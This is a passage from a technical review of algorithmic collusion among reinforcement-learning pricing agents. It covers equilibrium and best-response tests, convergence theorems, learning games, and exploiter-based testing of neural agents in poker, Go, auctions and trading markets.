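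Cooperation can also pass both tests. Many of the two-price simulations by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel ended with both sellers playing win-stay lose-shift. Any two sellers from those runs would keep charging the high price because they follow the same rule. Given the profits in that market, both sellers playing this rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium at any discount factor above about 0.26. Pairs can develop fewer different conventions when there are only two prices, so rematching should disrupt cooperation less in small games, whether or not the agents are in equilibrium.

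All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Cooperation survives a new partner | Cooperation collapses with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium with the original partner | Win-stay lose-shift with two prices | Rule A pairs and rule B pairs |
| Not in equilibrium with the original partner | Sellers that always charge 1.78 | Most of the audited pairs |

The audited pairs are in the bottom row because the best-response calculation found a profitable deviation in all but one of them. The rematching results would look much the same if the pairs belonged in the top row.

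### Rules of conduct and conventions

Rematching does show whether an agent has learned a general rule of conduct or only its half of a convention. Driving on the left is a convention and an equilibrium, yet even a driver who has learned it perfectly will crash in a country where people drive on the right. The trained sellers have learned something similar, and Calvano and colleagues recognised this in 2020 when they described coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that the high prices are specific to the pair, but it doesn't follow that neither agent can deter a rival.

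To find out whether a seller can protect its high price, a tester should pair it with a partner that plays a best response to it. Pairing it with a stranger can give the opposite result. A seller using rule A does badly with a stranger that uses rule B, but a best responder would also charge 1.78 because that is its most profitable choice. A seller that always charges 1.78 does well with similar strangers, but a best responder would charge 1.62 and cut that seller's profit from 0.322 to 0.238, not far above the competitive 0.223.

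Luo and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which they call cooperative robustness. They calculate what a policy and its best responder each earn, averaged over all starting states. If there are several best responses, they use the one that is worst for the policy. The audit's figure of 17.5 per cent measures only how much the best responder gains. Cooperative robustness also measures what the policy earns against that responder, so it distinguishes a policy that a rival can improve on while prices stay high from one that a rival can exploit.

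By this measure, some Q-learning policies kept colluding with a best responder. Policies trained with upper confidence bound, an algorithm that favours actions it has tried less often, colluded well with their training partners but were often easy to exploit. Luo and colleagues called a Q-learning policy robust if it ranked in the top third of those they had trained, so the label doesn't mean that the policy meets a fixed standard.

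An agent can score well against a best responder even if it and its training partner are not in equilibrium. Luo and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat trained alongside a partner that always cooperates. Tit-for-tat scores well because its best responder cooperates with it, but the trained pair is not in equilibrium because the tit-for-tat agent could earn more by defecting on its partner in every round. They also found no evidence of credible threats between the agents in their trained pairs, including pairs whose policies did well against a best responder.

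## When must learning that has settled be at an equilibrium?

Once two agents' policies have stopped changing, each agent faces a fixed rival, and a Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every state will find a best response to a fixed rival. If both policies are best responses from every state, the pair is in subgame-perfect equilibrium. This argument requires the policies to settle and the agents to then keep experimenting until their value estimates reflect each other's final policies. In the standard pricing simulations, however, the policies settle as experimentation dies out.

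One way to make the argument hold is to build the missing conditions into the learning rule. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues mention a convergence proof by Arslan and Yüksel that relies on coordinated exploration phases. Suppose that both agents keep their basic policies fixed for a long phase while trying other actions at random, and change policy only when the phase ends. Because neither basic policy changes during a phase, each agent's value estimates can become accurate. An agent that has found a better policy then switches to it, so the pair can settle only at an equilibrium (strictly, an equilibrium of the game with occasional random errors).

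In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat agents that learned this way would both switch to always cooperating, which is the best response to tit-for-tat from every state. After the next phase both would switch to always defecting and stay there. Two agents playing win-stay lose-shift would switch directly to always defecting, and two grim triggers would not change. The procedure eliminates habits that are not equilibria, but in two of these three pairs it also ends cooperation.

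### Being at rest and being stable

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, studied agents that store policies and values separately. The "actor" is a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the "critic" is a table of values used to improve it. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the probability x of taking an action in some state changes according to

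rate of change of x = k × x × (value of the action − average value of the agent's policy in that state)

where k is a positive constant. If an agent never takes an action, x is zero and stays at zero, however profitable the action would be. Every pair of deterministic policies is therefore at rest.

Two agents that always cooperate in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma are at rest, but they are not stable in the strict sense, which requires learning to return to the same point after any small disturbance. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Each agent's probability of defecting stays at zero if it starts at exactly zero, but if it starts at one in a million, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2k until defection takes over.

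Geng and colleagues prove that a pair of deterministic policies is stable in this sense if and only if, in every state, each agent's chosen action is strictly better than every alternative. By the one-shot deviation principle, such a pair is a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every deviation causes a loss. Their framework covers the prisoner's dilemma with one-round memory, which has four states. All four matched cooperative pairs tested earlier are at rest in this game, but only the grim triggers are stable. Tit-for-tat is unstable because an agent would gain by cooperating after mutual defection, and win-stay lose-shift is unstable because an agent would gain 0.2 by defecting once.

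Geng and colleagues find three stable outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma: always defecting, a version of grim trigger and, surprisingly, always cooperating. Their game differs from the usual one, so the stability of always cooperating may not show that learning can settle without an equilibrium. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent a benefit of b₁ in a prosperous environment or a smaller benefit, b₂, in a degraded one. The next round is prosperous if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects. The agents see only which environment they are in.

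Always cooperating is stable when δ(b₁ − b₂) is greater than c. For example, if c = 1, b₁ = 4, b₂ = 2 and δ = 0.9, two agents that always cooperate in a prosperous environment each earn 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30. An agent that defects once earns 4, then 1 in the degraded environment, then 3 per round again, for a total of 29.2. If it defected forever, it would earn only 22. Always cooperating is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game, because defecting degrades the environment and lowers the defector's later payoffs even if the other agent keeps cooperating. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, defecting has no such effect and always cooperating is not stable.

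The theorem assumes that the agents collect a very large batch of experience before each update, that the critic learns much faster than the actor, and that both take small steps. Under these idealised conditions, the actor always works from accurate values. Geng and colleagues warn that agents with small batches may form inaccurate values and make systematically biased updates. Values also become harder to estimate accurately as the policies become nearly deterministic, because a batch then contains few visits to off-path states.

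A common way to keep an actor-critic agent exploring is to reward it for randomness, with a weight η. The resting points at which agents still randomise are then quantal response equilibria, in which an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/η). These are close to Nash equilibria when η is small, but not identical to them. In the two-environment game, a moderate η removed the risk of ending in mutual defection but also slightly reduced cooperation. In a version of matching pennies, where one agent wins if the two actions match and the other if they differ, no resting point was stable without the reward for randomness. The policies instead cycled forever or, when the agents were patient, moved chaotically.

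### When only equilibria can be learned

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, gives conditions under which learners that settle at a point must have reached an equilibrium. His agents choose from a continuous range of actions, and in each state s the policy ρ(s) takes a small step towards whatever currently looks best:

new ρ(s) = old ρ(s) + αₜ × [best action in s according to the agent's values − old ρ(s) + noise]

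The step size αₜ shrinks to zero, slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity but fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite, as with 1/t. The noise is permanent. Play must be able to get from any state to any other under any policies. The agents' value estimates must come to track the true values against their rivals' current policies, apart from a small and well-behaved bias. Possnig notes that the ordinary Q-learning update does not by itself guarantee this tracking.

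Under these assumptions, the policies eventually follow a differential equation in which each policy moves towards the best response to the others:

rate of change of ρ = best response to ρ − ρ

The right-hand side of the equation is zero only when every agent is playing a best response, so the resting points are equilibria from every state. Possnig proves that the agents reach each stable equilibrium with positive probability and each unstable one with probability zero. If the values are slightly biased, the agents end up at an approximate equilibrium. The proof does not guarantee that the agents settle, since the equation may also lead to cycles or more complicated behaviour.

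Some equilibria are therefore impossible to learn, sometimes including the competitive one. Possnig shows this in a market where two firms choose quantities and the price is randomly high or low, with a low price more likely when total output is larger. Near an equilibrium, a one-unit error in a rival's output changes a firm's best output by an amount b. If b is between −1 and 1, errors shrink as the firms adjust to each other. When the firms have no memory, b is between −1 and 0 in this market, so the one-round equilibrium is stable.

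Memory adds a term to b, because a rival's error also changes how likely the firms are to move to another state. If b was −0.5 and the extra term is −0.7, the total is −1.2 and errors grow. When the state is last period's price, the extra term is zero. Possnig also constructs a two-state rule in which a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. With some demand and cost functions, this rule makes the one-round equilibrium unstable and creates a collusive equilibrium in which the firms produce little in state A and a lot in state B. A firm that overproduces in A makes the switch to B more likely, and a firm that underproduces in B makes a high price more likely, which keeps both firms in B.

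Possnig gives a numerical example in which the collusive equilibrium is stable. Simulated learners that started close to the one-round equilibrium ended up near the collusive one.

### Starting close to an equilibrium

The main theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues addresses the converse question of when ordinary Q-learners in a repeated game stay at an equilibrium. If the agents' Q-tables start close enough to those of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the learning rate is small enough, then with high probability their greedy policies never leave it. Together with the folk theorem for agents with finite memory, this means that patient learners could stay at almost any payoffs above the lowest level their rivals can force on them.

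The proof applies only under very restrictive conditions. It assumes that the learning rate for a Q-table entry is γ/n after n visits, and that each agent explores with probability γ/t in period t. The pair of sellers that charge 1.78 after matching prices and 1.54 otherwise are in a strict equilibrium of the 15-price game at δ = 0.95, and the smallest loss from any single deviation is about 0.036. For the proof to apply to them, every entry in both Q-tables must start within a quarter of that loss, or 0.009, of its equilibrium value, which is around 6.4. To guarantee with 90 per cent probability that the policies do not change, γ must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With γ that small, the chance that either seller explores even once in ten million periods is about one in a million.

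The proof's bounds are probably far from tight, so equilibria may well attract learners under much milder conditions. But at these settings a stable habit would last just as long. Two sellers with no punishment in their policies and a mistaken table would also go on charging 1.78 for ten million periods, because they would almost never try anything else. In principle they would eventually find the mistake, since exploration at rate γ/t sums to infinity, but the theorem doesn't help an observer tell an equilibrium from a stable habit in practice.

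Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove a version for agents that adjust their policies directly, using estimated gradients. These agents learn to behave correctly after every history that still occurs, but small errors in their responses to deviations can remain once deviations have stopped, so the limit need not be subgame perfect. If the agents observe different signals about past play, they may settle on policies that fail the usual equilibrium standard for such games. Each agent still does best among the limited-memory strategies it can use.

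Requiring strictness excludes equilibria in which agents must randomise, including the subgame-perfect ones in Klein's game of alternating prices. It does not favour collusion, since repeating a strict one-round equilibrium in every state also meets the requirement. The chance that learners reach a given equilibrium depends on the size of the region of starting tables that lead to it, a question Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave to future work.

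### The standard simulations

The pricing experiment of Calvano and colleagues meets few of these conditions.

| Assumption in the convergence theorems | In the 2020 pricing experiment |
|---|---|
| Agents never stop experimenting | Exploration fades so fast that each agent would make only about 250,000 random choices in an endless run |
| Play keeps returning to every state | A settled pair visits one state or a short cycle |
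| Values, or gradients computed from them, are accurate for the rival's current policy | Many off-path entries reflect policies the rival no longer plays |
| Policies change much more slowly than values | One table serves both purposes, so a single update can change the preferred price |
| Learning rates shrink towards zero | The learning rate is constant |

The first two rows matter most. If the agents stop experimenting, learning can settle at any resting point, including the unstable ones that Possnig's theorem rules out, and the usual rule for ending training detects only that the agents are at rest. The last row matters least, because a constant learning rate causes no trouble once the rival follows a fixed deterministic policy.

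A tester could check for stability by leaving a little exploration on after the policies settle, but this is slow. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, a seller in its settled state tries any given one of the 15 prices about once in 1,500 periods. Finding a profitable sequence of several prices would take far longer. The exact best-response calculation gives the answer for a frozen pair much faster.

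### Regret that allows for rivals' reactions

A guarantee can also come from a condition on each agent's record of play. Calibrated regret and most similar measures are calculated as if the rivals would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. Two tit-for-tat agents that cooperate do badly by that standard. Each has a regret of 2 in every round, because defecting against a cooperating rival scores 5 instead of 3.

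*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of regret in which rivals react to the changed history. Tit-for-tat then answers a defection with a defection, and the best an agent could have done over a known number of rounds is to cooperate until the last one and then defect. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of 2 for the whole game rather than 2 per round, so its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

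No learning rule can keep this kind of regret low against every possible rival. One rival might defect forever after the agent's first defection, and another might defect forever unless the agent defects in the first round. The agent cannot tell which rival it faces until it has made its first move, and the wrong move lowers its payoff in every later round. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that the measure needs limits on the players' memories and on how much the comparison strategy may vary over time.

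They give three algorithms for keeping the regret low. One requires a powerful optimisation routine, another minimises a simplified version of the regret, and the third works when the rivals change their strategies slowly. If all players can keep this regret or its simplified version low, they can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria. This result is more closely tied to the repeated game than ordinary regret is, but it applies to algorithms designed to keep this regret low, so it does not extend to a pair of Q-learners just because their prices are steady.

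### A game between learning rules

An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no final policy to test. Its owner has chosen a rule for changing policies, and a rival's owner can respond by choosing a different rule. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) distinguishes the base game, in which agents take actions, from the learning game, in which their owners simultaneously choose learning algorithms. A learning algorithm turns the history so far into a policy, and an owner's payoff is its agent's long-run average reward. A learning equilibrium, a concept the paper credits to Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game.

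Two learners can reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game without being in learning equilibrium. Suppose that two programs always end up playing a best response to whatever they face, and that they settle on mutual cooperation, worth 3 per round to each. One owner could replace its program with a stubborn one that alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as the other program cooperates, and otherwise defects forever. The remaining learner's best response is to keep cooperating, which averages 1.5 per round instead of 1, while the stubborn program averages 4 instead of 3.

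Clifton and Riché propose learning tit-for-tat, which is meant to remove the incentive to make such replacements. Each agent trains one policy to maximise the two agents' combined reward and another to minimise its counterpart's reward. It also fits two models to the counterpart's actions. In the first, the counterpart is learning the same cooperative policy, with an unknown amount of randomness, while the second allows any policy. If the second fits clearly better, the agent switches to the punishing policy for an episode of 20 rounds and signals that it is doing so.

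Clifton and Riché tested learning tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a grid game where agents collect coins. Two agents using it learned to cooperate with each other. An agent using it also ended up cooperating with an exploiter that simulated its opponent's test for defection and defected whenever it expected to escape detection. Against an ordinary selfish learner, the agent kept punishing, which left both with low payoffs.

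Clifton and Riché then treated the choice of program as a game over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual cooperation worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. One owner chose how tolerant its test should be, while the other chose between learning tit-for-tat and the exploiter, each with three settings. In the only equilibrium, the first owner usually chose a tolerant test and occasionally a strict one, and the second usually chose learning tit-for-tat and occasionally an exploiter. Their average payoffs were −1.23 and −1.08. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the standard errors, which reach 0.1, are as large as many of the payoff differences that determine them. The equilibrium also covers only these few programs, so an owner might do better with one that Clifton and Riché did not include. The method assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that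 their owners have agreed on what to maximise together.

### Would competing designers choose collusive learners?

If designers choose learning rules competitively, they might not choose the ones that produce high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, with ten possible values for each. They simulated all one million combinations 40 times each, in a market with seven possible prices where the cheaper seller gets every customer. A designer's payoff was its Q-learner's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including the rounds spent learning.

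The game had one equilibrium, in which both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The programs' prices were not perfect best responses to each other, but neither designer could gain by choosing other settings. Both designers preferred a program that heavily discounts the future, even though they cared equally about every round, so a program's discount factor may not reflect how patient its owner is.

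Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strongly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so the game does not directly test whether either would gain from a rate that falls over time, like the one in the 2020 experiment. Exploration also reduces profits more over the game's short horizon than it would for a program trained in a simulator before use. The result does show that if two identical learners reach high prices, that is weak evidence that separate firms would deploy such learners.

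*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) gives designers a different choice and finds more cooperation. Its Q-learners have no memory of past moves and never stop exploring. Each chooses the action with the highest total of Q-value and a fixed bonus, which can favour cooperation. Each designer picks the bonus size that earns its own program the most.

A bonus for cooperating can benefit an agent because ordinary Q-learners sometimes fall into what Compte calls a Q-trap, where both come to prefer defection and escape only if they happen to try cooperating at about the same time. A bias towards cooperation lowers an agent's payoff when its rival defects, but it makes these traps rarer and shorter. Too large a bonus cannot be an equilibrium, because an unbiased rival would learn to defect against an agent that nearly always cooperates. With intermediate bonuses, Compte finds equilibria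 with substantial cooperation, even when random shocks to each agent's payoffs make the traps harder to leave. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the biased learners mostly charge more than the one-round equilibrium price, with occasional disorderly phases.

These agents' policies cannot react to a rival's last move, but the agents can react through learning. When a rival starts to defect, cooperation earns less, its Q-value falls, and the agent soon defects too. A tester who froze the agent would remove this reaction and wrongly conclude that defecting against it carries no penalty. However, in Compte's equilibria each designer can change only the bonus, so switching to an entirely different program might still be profitable.

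### High prices without a written threat

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that near-monopoly prices can be an equilibrium even when sellers may choose any algorithm. Two sellers with no costs compete for a fixed demand of 1, and in the simplest case the one with the lower price serves all of it. The highest possible price is 1, which is also the monopoly price. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret in the long run. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner does.

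This can keep prices high. Suppose the second seller draws prices between 0.37 and 1 so that its price is at least p with probability 0.37/p. A learner that charges any price p in that range then earns p × 0.37/p, or 0.37. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, so the learner settles there. It sells only when the second seller draws a price of 1, which happens 37 per cent of the time, so it earns about 0.37. The second seller makes all the other sales, at lower prices, and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, against almost nothing under competition. The exact figures are 1/e for each seller and 2/e for the buyers' average price, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtain the same average price numerically.

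Neither owner can gain by changing its algorithm. The second seller never reacts, so the learner can do no better than charge the best price against a fixed distribution of prices, and it already does. The second seller would gain at first by always charging slightly less than the learner, but the learner's high price would then no longer sell anything, and the learner would start undercutting in turn.

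The best-response test for frozen policies would give the opposite result. If a tester froze the learner at a price just below 1, the second seller could undercut it permanently and earn nearly 1 instead of 0.37. A regret audit would flag the second seller for the same reason and pass the learner. Both results would be correct for the recorded prices, but neither would account for the learner's continuing adjustment, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

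Whether this is collusion without threats depends on what counts as a threat. Neither program contains an instruction to punish, and the learner lowers its price only when doing so raises its profit. Yet the price cut has the same effect on the rival as a punishment, and it is credible because it is profitable for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the equilibrium as involving no threats, though they also make the narrower claim that neither algorithm explicitly encodes one. The narrower claim is enough to refute the view that high prices must come either from explicitly encoded threats or from a failure to optimise.

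They also prove a result that does not require equilibrium. If one seller uses any algorithm that does at least as well in the long run as the best single price, and the other earns at least what random pricing would bring, both get a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, though the fraction they can prove is small. The high prices also depend on the two sellers using different kinds of algorithm. Prices become competitive when both sellers have no calibrated regret. In the simplest market, they also become competitive when both use one of several common learning algorithms that favour whichever price has done best on average so far.

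## How are neural-network and language-model agents tested?

The exact best-response calculation requires a list of every state, which is impossible to produce for most neural-network agents. Heads-up no-limit poker, a standard test for game-playing programs, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The trading agents described below base each sale on all earlier prices and their own earlier sales. By the ninth of ten periods, this history contains 16 numbers. Even if each number could take only 15 values, there would be more than 10¹⁸ possible histories. A network may also output probabilities instead of a single action, so one run of play shows only one of many possible outcomes. Training reaches so few off-path histories that the network's responses to most of them are extrapolations.

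Researchers therefore search for a profitable deviation instead of calculating the best one. They train a new agent, the exploiter, against the agents they want to test and measure how much it gains.

### Training an exploiter

1. Freeze all the agents. If their policies are random, keep the randomness, because a policy without it is a different policy.
2. Remove one agent and put a new learner in its place.
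3. Train the learner to maximise the removed agent's payoff, with the same discount factor.
4. Freeze the learner, play new games with it, and compare its results with those of the agent it replaced:

   estimated best-response gain = exploiter's average payoff − original agent's average payoff

5. Repeat this for every agent, preferably with several learners each time.

Apart from sampling error, an exploiter's measured gain is a lower bound on the most an agent could gain by deviating. If an exploiter gains 10 per cent, the agents are not in equilibrium at any tolerance below 10 per cent. If it gains nothing, the original agent may already have been playing a best response, or the exploiter may have missed a profitable deviation.

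The new games in step 4 matter when there are several exploiters. Suppose a tester trains 20, none of them is really better than the original agent, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.5. The highest of the 20 measured gains will be about 0.9 on average, just by luck. The tester should pick the best exploiter using one set of games and measure its gain in another.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to estimate exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to the opponent that does best against it, in two-player zero-sum games. The policy is frozen and played against an exploiter that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The exploiter can query the frozen policy during the search. The paper first tested the method on games and opponents for which the exact exploitability was known.

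| Frozen policy | Game | Share of the exact value that the exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Leduc poker (a very small poker game) | 86% |
| Trained actor-critic agent | Leduc poker | 93% |
| Trained actor-critic agent | Liar's Dice | 97% |
| Random play | No-limit poker with four kinds of bet | 99% |
| Always calls | No-limit poker with four kinds of bet | 69% |

The last row shows that the method missed much of the value against a player that always calls, which is about as simple as an opponent can be. An older method that used a hand-written poker rule found 99 per cent of the value against that player but only 65 per cent against random play. A tester who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated how much could be won from one of the two players.

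Testing an agent requires an exploiter because matches against strong opponents can understate how much the agent can lose. In Leduc poker, a program very close to equilibrium beat the trained actor-critic agent by 0.72 per game, while the exploiter beat it by about 2.2. The near-equilibrium program won by less because equilibrium play protects a player from losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

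The method is also slow. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an exploiter for a Leduc poker policy, while computing the exact best response takes 30 microseconds. They see no strong argument for using the approximation where the exact calculation is feasible.

### When the exploiter finds nothing

In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Those later versions were still far from unbeatable. The program's network, playing without search, could not beat the lowest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, and the full program could not beat any setting above the fifth. Timbers and colleagues believe the exploiter failed because it won no games early in training and so had no wins to learn from.

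In Go, by contrast, the program under test won every game against two established Go programs, but the exploiter learned to beat it reliably. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed in a position that was a loss under the computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the program the win. The weakness is real under the rules the program played by, but it has little to do with skill at Go.

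The first result matters more for cooperating agents. A plan to exploit a trained seller may require several unprofitable price cuts before it becomes profitable, and an exploiter that never makes enough cuts to reach that point will learn to cooperate. The tester would then see the exploiter fail and the price stay high, as in equilibrium.

Several checks make a failed search more informative. The tester can start the exploiter as a copy of the agent it replaces, so it begins with the same payoff and only has to find an improvement. Training for longer and trying a different learning algorithm help to show whether the first search stopped too early. The most useful check is probably to run the same exploiter against a policy with a known weakness, such as a seller that never punishes price cuts or one that punishes only the first of two consecutive cuts. If the exploiter misses the known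 weakness, its failure against the trained agent is only weak evidence that the agent can't be exploited.

Exploiters can also be used during training. *ApproxED* (2023) presents two methods that approximate exploitability with learned best responses and adjust the players' strategies to minimise that approximation. The final score needs an independent check, because the strategies may have adapted to the weaknesses of the exploiters used in training.

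### Starting the exploiter off path

A test for subgame perfection must also start the exploiter from positions that the agents would not normally reach. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter facing a tit-for-tat agent gains nothing if it starts from mutual cooperation, but it can gain 17 if it starts after mutual defection.

The tester can create such positions by forcing one or both agents to choose different actions for a few rounds. The exploiter then trains from many of these positions, and the tester records its gain from each. If a network keeps a memory of past rounds, the tester has to feed it the whole altered history, since changing only the latest prices would leave its memory based on the original history.

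Sampling starting positions can disprove subgame perfection but cannot establish it. If a profitable deviation exists from 1 per cent of positions, 300 random starts will miss all of those positions about 5 per cent of the time, even with a perfect exploiter. Random prices also rarely resemble those in the third round of a price war, so a tester interested in punishment should also force a deviation and start the exploiter at each step of the agents' responses.

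### Bounding the gain from above in auctions

A lower bound can never confirm an equilibrium, so some researchers have looked for upper bounds. They have made the most progress in sequential auctions, which sell several items one after another. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) trained neural networks to bid and then estimated how much any bidder could gain by changing strategy.

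Their verifier divides everything a bidder might observe, and every bid it might make, into a grid. It simulates many auctions against the frozen opponents, then finds the strategy with one bid per grid cell that would have earned the most. With enough simulations and then a fine enough grid, the estimated gain from switching strategies is provably at least as large as the true gain. This holds only if small changes in what the opponents observe never cause large changes in their bids, and if payoffs also change smoothly.

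Both conditions exclude hidden triggers. Pieroth and colleagues give the example of a follower that rewards the leader only if the leader's action is exactly √2. No grid of fractions contains √2, so the verifier never finds the reward. Trained sellers that start a price war over tiny price differences would cause the same problem. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover auctions for indivisible items, where payoffs aren't smooth because a slightly higher bid can win the whole item.

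An auction with a known equilibrium shows how accurate the verifier is in practice. Three bidders compete for two items in two first-price rounds, and each wants one item and values it at a random amount between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids a third of their value in the first round and half in the second. If the opponents follow this rule, no bidder can gain by deviating from it, so any gain or loss the verifier estimates from deviating is error. With too few simulations, it estimated large gains because it picked the strategy that happened to score best in them. With many simulations and a coarse grid, it estimated negative gains.

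Pieroth and colleagues report small estimated best-response gains for the trained networks at their standard settings. In the two-round second-price auction, the estimate was 0.002, or about 0.8 per cent of the 0.25 that a bidder expects to earn. In the four-round first-price auction, it was −0.0016. A true best-response gain cannot be negative, so this estimate is too low, and an estimate made at a finite resolution isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the gain.

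The verifier took about two minutes for a two-stage game and about five hours for a four-stage game, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of stages. It therefore can't be applied directly to games with hundreds of pricing periods.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) sets a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium judged before the auction starts. It bounds what a bidder could gain by changing strategy after any earlier rounds and for any value it places on the items, given what the bidder should by then believe about the others. This standard is the counterpart of subgame perfection for games with private information. The bound applies to strategies that the paper's own algorithm computes. These strategies use the same bid for all values within each of a finite number of ranges. The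 proof relies on that simple form, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary trained network.

### Neural networks that set prices

Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests neural networks in the market of Calvano and colleagues, but with a continuous range of prices. Each seller uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness during training. One network takes the two sellers' last prices and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the seller draws its next price. In 100 runs of 50,000 periods each, the sellers ended with an average profit gain of about 30 per cent. Tabular Q-learners took around a million periods to settle, but at much higher profits.

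To test for punishment, Frick froze the networks and made each seller charge its average price without randomness. After 50 periods, one seller switched for one period to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price, then returned to its policy. The switch did not increase the seller's profit in 36 per cent of cases.

The paper calls these cases mutual best responses, but the test cannot establish that. The 36 per cent figure counts each seller in each run separately, so the share of pairs in which both sellers pass could be lower but not higher. The test also checks only one-period deviations, after which the deviator returns to its learned policy. Of the audited tabular pairs, 92 per cent passed a similar test, but only one pair was in equilibrium.

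Frick also checked some longer deviations. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when the seller repeated the same price for five periods. About 30 per cent of all cases pass both tests. Even in those cases, the seller's best response could still be to vary its price from period to period or to undercut for more than five periods, which neither test covers.

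The pass rate doesn't rise consistently with collusion either. It was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, and 29 per cent after 30,000. When a seller already charges close to its best one-period price, the forced deviation gains it almost nothing, so small price movements afterwards determine whether the total gain is positive.

The profitable deviations typically raised profit by hundredths of a per cent or less. These gains are small mostly because the test averages them over 100 periods, so they are weak evidence that the sellers were near equilibrium. For example, at a profit gain of 30 per cent, two sellers with equal prices would charge about 1.56. The best one-period cut, to 1.51, would raise a seller's profit by about 0.9 per cent in that period. Averaged over 100 periods, the gain is 0.009 per cent even if the rival never reacts. The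 median gain in the tests was 0.003 per cent, and three-quarters of the gains were below 0.017 per cent. Sellers that never punished price cuts would produce gains of about the same size. A seller that undercut such a rival in every period would gain the full 0.9 per cent.

The sellers' training objective makes the results harder to interpret. They maximise their average profit per period over an infinite future, without discounting. A temporary gain does not change that average, so a one-period price cut followed by a return to the old prices has no effect on it, whether or not the rival punishes the cut. Two sellers that always charged 1.56 would therefore have no profitable one-period deviation under this objective, even though either could raise its average profit by undercutting forever. The one-shot deviation principle fails here because it relies on discounting.

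Frick deals with this by comparing profits over 100 periods and, separately, by applying a discount factor of 0.95. The choice is reasonable because the networks' value estimates reflect temporary gains during learning. But the sellers never learned to maximise either measure, and a lower discount factor would make more deviations profitable. Lasting deviations are the ones worth testing for agents with this objective.

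An almost exact test of these sellers looks feasible. With the randomness switched off, each seller's next price depends only on both sellers' last prices. A grid of 200 prices per seller would give 40,000 states and 8 million combinations of state and price, which a computer can process quickly. The tester could then play the best policy found on the grid against the actual network. The resulting profit would be a lower bound on what a best response earns, even if the grid introduced errors.

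In the same market, another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), colluded fastest and most profitably, reaching profit gains above 80 per cent within about 5,000 periods. Frick reports that these sellers kept their prices high but did not punish deviations, which makes their behaviour the clearest case of a stable habit.

### Trading agents that punish too much

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) studies two PPO agents that must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both agents, partly for that period and partly permanently, so each gets a better price by selling before the other. They would do best jointly if each sold ten units per period.

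In a two-period version with the same price effects, each agent is tempted to sell more in the first period. If both sell half their units in each period, each loses 25.0 relative to the starting price. An agent that sells 58 units in the first period while the other still sells half loses 24.8. In equilibrium, both sell about 56 units in the first period, and each loses 25.2.

The benchmark in the ten-period game is the closed-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's plan specifies what to sell in every period depending on the situation, rather than following a schedule fixed in advance. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than in this equilibrium but higher costs than under full cooperation.

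Koulouris and Campajola then trained an exploiter against a fixed schedule equal to the average of the learned sales. The exploiter found a profitable deviation every time. They forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation, then let both agents continue with their learned policies. The other agent sold faster over the next few periods, by less than about a tenth of a unit at a time. This was enough to make the deviation unprofitable in all 10,000 test cases.

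The fixed schedule could not react, so the exploiter's success shows only that the agents would have reason to deviate if nobody responded. The forced trade shows that the response deters one deviation. Neither experiment measures the best response to an agent that reacts. Measuring it would require training the exploiter against the frozen policy itself, which would be a small change to the existing setup.

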